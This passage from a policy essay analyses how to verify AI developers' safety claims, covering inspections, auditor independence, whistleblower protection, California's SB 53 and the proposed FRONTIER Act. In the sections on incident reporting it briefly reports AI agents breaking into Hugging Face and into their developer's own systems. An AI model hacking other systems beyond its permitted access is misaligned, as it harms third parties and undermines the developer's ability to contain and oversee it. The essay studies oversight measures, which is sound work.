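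If checks are unscheduled, companies can't limit their good behavior to the days when they expect a visit. But unscheduled checks also disrupt work and bring outsiders into sensitive systems at short notice. Companies could vet a pool of inspectors in advance, so that only the date and the choice of records would be a surprise.

Auditors whom the company neither picks nor pays have less reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat experiment suggested. In AI, auditors who move between rival developers could carry secrets from one to another, and newly assigned auditors have to learn unfamiliar systems. A neutral body could reduce both problems by assigning each auditor to one company for a few years, then barring them from working with its competitors for a time.

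### People who come forward

Inspectors will still miss things that employees know. Protecting those who speak up changes the calculation for a company that is deciding whether to report a failure. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the company 10 and outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering a failure it hid. The extra penalty for concealment then had to be at least 40 for honesty to pay. Two kinds of protection reduce that figure:

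| | Smallest penalty for concealment that makes reporting pay |
|---|---|
| No protection | 40 |
| Protection for self-reporters halves the cost of disclosure | 20 |
| Protected whistleblowers raise the detection rate to 50% | 10 |
| Both | 5 |

Since the 1970s, American aviation has protected people who report their own mistakes. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. If a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation, the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often such events happen, because people choose whether to report.

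The drawback of such protection is that some careless people escape punishment. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI, where a description of an incident might reveal which of half a dozen companies was involved.

### Refusals, exits and a fixed review

A voluntary regime can, with very little effort, publish a list of the companies invited to join, those that declined, those that left and every commitment that each one changed, with the old wording beside the new. Nobody outside the American testing framework can tell whether a developer has refused a review. A list would show this, but it would also put pressure on companies to join and might make a company with a good reason for refusing look guilty, although that company could publish its reasons.

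A regime also needs an evaluation date and a pass mark, both set in advance. Otherwise each side can wait for the results and then argue for the standard that suits it. Suppose the organisers want to pass companies that violate 1% of their duties and fail those that violate 5%. If they examine 60 random records and allow no violations, they will fail the 5% company about 95% of the time, but they will also fail the 1% company 45% of the time. A fairer test requires more records. If they examine 200 and allow up to four violations, the 1% company will pass about 95% of the time and the 5% company less than 3% of the time.

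The criteria should also cover missing data, because companies have more reason to hide failures when legislators will use the record to decide whether to pass a law. Legislators could announce that any company without adequate records on the review date will face mandatory reporting, regardless of how other companies performed.

Criteria fixed in advance may turn out to be wrong, and one legislature usually can't bind the next. But legislators who departed from a published standard would at least have to explain why.

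### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already combines voluntary and binding elements. Since January 2026, it has required developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, but they largely decide what it says. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

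California's *SB 53* also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about their compliance with their own frameworks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

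Self-reports under California's SB 53 should be somewhat more informative than those under an ordinary pledge, because a lie can cost the company money. But if a company has only a 5% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs it $50,000 on average. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The penalty gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks.

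SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. The main protections cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that nobody reads the security alerts may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

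### What incident reporting has produced so far

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

California's first AI safety law faced its first big test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A company could therefore comply with the incident rules without reporting that its agents had hacked another firm.

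A month later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would include the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The internal incident may be just as informative about whether a developer can contain its models.

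The public has learned little from the reports companies did have to file. The law exempts them from public records requests (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). State officials may pass them, possibly with redactions, to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

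A total alone would have the same weakness as any other count of violations. Without naming any company, the office could make the total more useful by adding how many developers the law covers, how many reports it judged to be below the threshold, and whether the company, an employee or an outsider discovered each incident.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first set out "trust but verify", the approach behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. So far, California has relied on companies' claims much more than it has verified them. The Carnegie report calls for the state to strengthen its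 system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Two newer laws are meant to help with verification. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, with selection criteria due in May 2027. A company that gets such an audit can cite it if it is later sued over harm from its AI, although the audit won't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, so the companies with the most to hide can still avoid it.

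*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that the state published in November. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and it would require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, along with wider incident reporting. It would also be able to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

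### The clearinghouse and the listing standards

Other proposals would add the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they select. That is slightly overstated, because the UK's government institute also tests models, but it describes most of the public record. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opt in.

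A clearinghouse would separate auditors from the companies they check, as the new rules in Gujarat did. Its weakness is that joining is voluntary, so the most careless developers could stay out, though the clearinghouse could at least publish the names of those that declined.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed adding AI safety requirements to its listing standards, the conditions a company must meet for its shares to trade there. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the proposals would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. Anthropic's securities filing in November showed that a company can disclose more to investors than it does in its ordinary safety publications. But companies choose where to list, so a developer that disliked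 the standards could use another exchange or stay private. The examinations may also fail to show how well the safeguards work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that five members of the House of Representatives from both parties are sponsoring, would not depend on companies opting in. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

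| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have a yearly audit of compliance with it |
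| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier assess whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill separates two judgements that are often confused in voluntary regimes. The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, and the licensed verifier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier must make a large political judgement as well as a technical one. These duties would not measure what a company would have done without them.

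Several provisions would make it harder for a failing company to appear safe. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not protect itself by promising almost nothing. Verifiers would send each assessment to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. Both verifiers and companies would have to keep the reports and supporting materials for at least five years. The definition of a critical incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face case.

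The main weakness is that developers would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. They could not make payment depend on an auditor's findings, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But a similar threat did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. A better safeguard in the bill would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. If the under secretary ordered these assessments at random, and from a different verifier, they would resemble Gujarat's repeat measurements.

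The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap for employees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft with some of the same sponsors, had a subtitle that included whistleblower protections, but Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such section in the FRONTIER Act. According to the summary, which names SB 53 as a target, the act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting. If the federal definition of an incident proved too narrow, California could not require broader reporting.

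OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an inspector sees. A detailed account of how a developer guards its model weights could help someone steal them. But the inspector can read the account in confidence and publish how many safeguards she checked, how many failed and how serious the failures were. If describing a weakness would help an attacker, she can wait to publish the description until the company has fixed the weakness. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish.

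It is hard to stop companies from using security as a general excuse to withhold information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a document would have to describe and justify the redaction. The government would get an unredacted copy, and if officials considered redactions in the verifiers' assessments too broad, they could challenge them. An inspector could also state in the public version whether the missing material would change her conclusions, as METR was allowed to do after its review of Anthropic.

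Confidential access leaves disclosure up to the government, which may have its own reasons for secrecy, as with the White House's unpublished testing framework. Embarrassing results would be harder to hide if a body outside the agency that runs the regime, such as GAO or a congressional committee, also reviewed them. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry, but that requirement would not itself give GAO the verifiers' findings to review.

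Delayed publication is a better way to handle many trade secrets. A method that speeds up AI research may be valuable to a rival today but worth little in a year, once the rival has found it or something better. The regulator could read the evidence immediately and the public could read it 12 months later, with extensions for secrets that remain valuable. Legislators who had to decide before then would also need confidential access.

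Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for the largest ones. A developer that barely qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $333 million a year on AI development. A $5 million audit would be 1.5% of that. A start-up with $20 million to spend could not afford the same audit, which is a good reason for duties to increase with company size.

Qualified inspectors may be harder to find than money. METR's work at Anthropic examined one question at one company and took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If checking each of the four points in the Joint Commitment took as long, checking all six signatories once would take about 13 person-years. Any one of the signatories could pay for that, but few people have the skills and are independent of the companies. If inspectors can't check everything, they could choose at random which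 commitments to examine each year, without telling the companies in advance.

### Should legislators wait for better evidence?

California's recent history shows both sides of this dispute. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and a shutdown mechanism for the most powerful models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because, he said, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to the narrower SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says the veto was a mistake.

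The case for waiting is that a bad rule can be hard to remove. According to Ziosi, AI changes so quickly that early action could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. The EU's binding rule on car emissions, for example, entrenched a flawed test. In a related criticism of a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found no agreed methods for evaluating dangers such as recursive self-improvement and loss of control. It also noted that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of which incidents companies must report was still unsettled.

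In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential to good policy. But they argue that legislators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence depends on what companies disclose and what is easy to measure. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first goal of regulation should be to produce evidence, through measures such as incident reporting, independent assessments and whistleblower protection.

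The earlier calculation supports their argument. Suppose a legislator will vote for binding rules only if she is 80% sure that a company is complying badly. She starts at 50% and has only the company's self-report. A clean report lowers her estimate to 47%. An admission of failure raises it to 75%, which is still too low, and only 15% of badly complying companies would make one. An independent check would fail 80% of those companies, and a failure would raise her estimate to 94%. Her standard may be reasonable, but she can't reach it without the kind of check that companies are free to refuse.

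The two sides disagree less about reporting rules than about rules on conduct. Ziosi also wants governments to generate evidence, and presents SB 53 as a way to do it. A rule that companies must keep records and admit inspectors is fairly easy to correct if it works badly. SB 53's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the best-known failure of the law's first year, but the error was obvious within weeks, and even OpenAI asked the state to fix it. Record-keeping and inspection rules can still do harm, for example by occupying scarce experts or making companies neglect whatever the inspectors don't examine, so they should have a review date too.

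The argument for producing evidence first applies less well to California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, because if the danger is real, the first conclusive evidence might be a disaster. But a mistaken cap could hold back useful research, and there is no agreed way to measure when a company has reached it. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can at least estimate how much AI is accelerating research when a company lets them in. Making such access compulsory would give legislators a better basis for setting a cap, and some warning if they could no longer safely wait for a precise measure.
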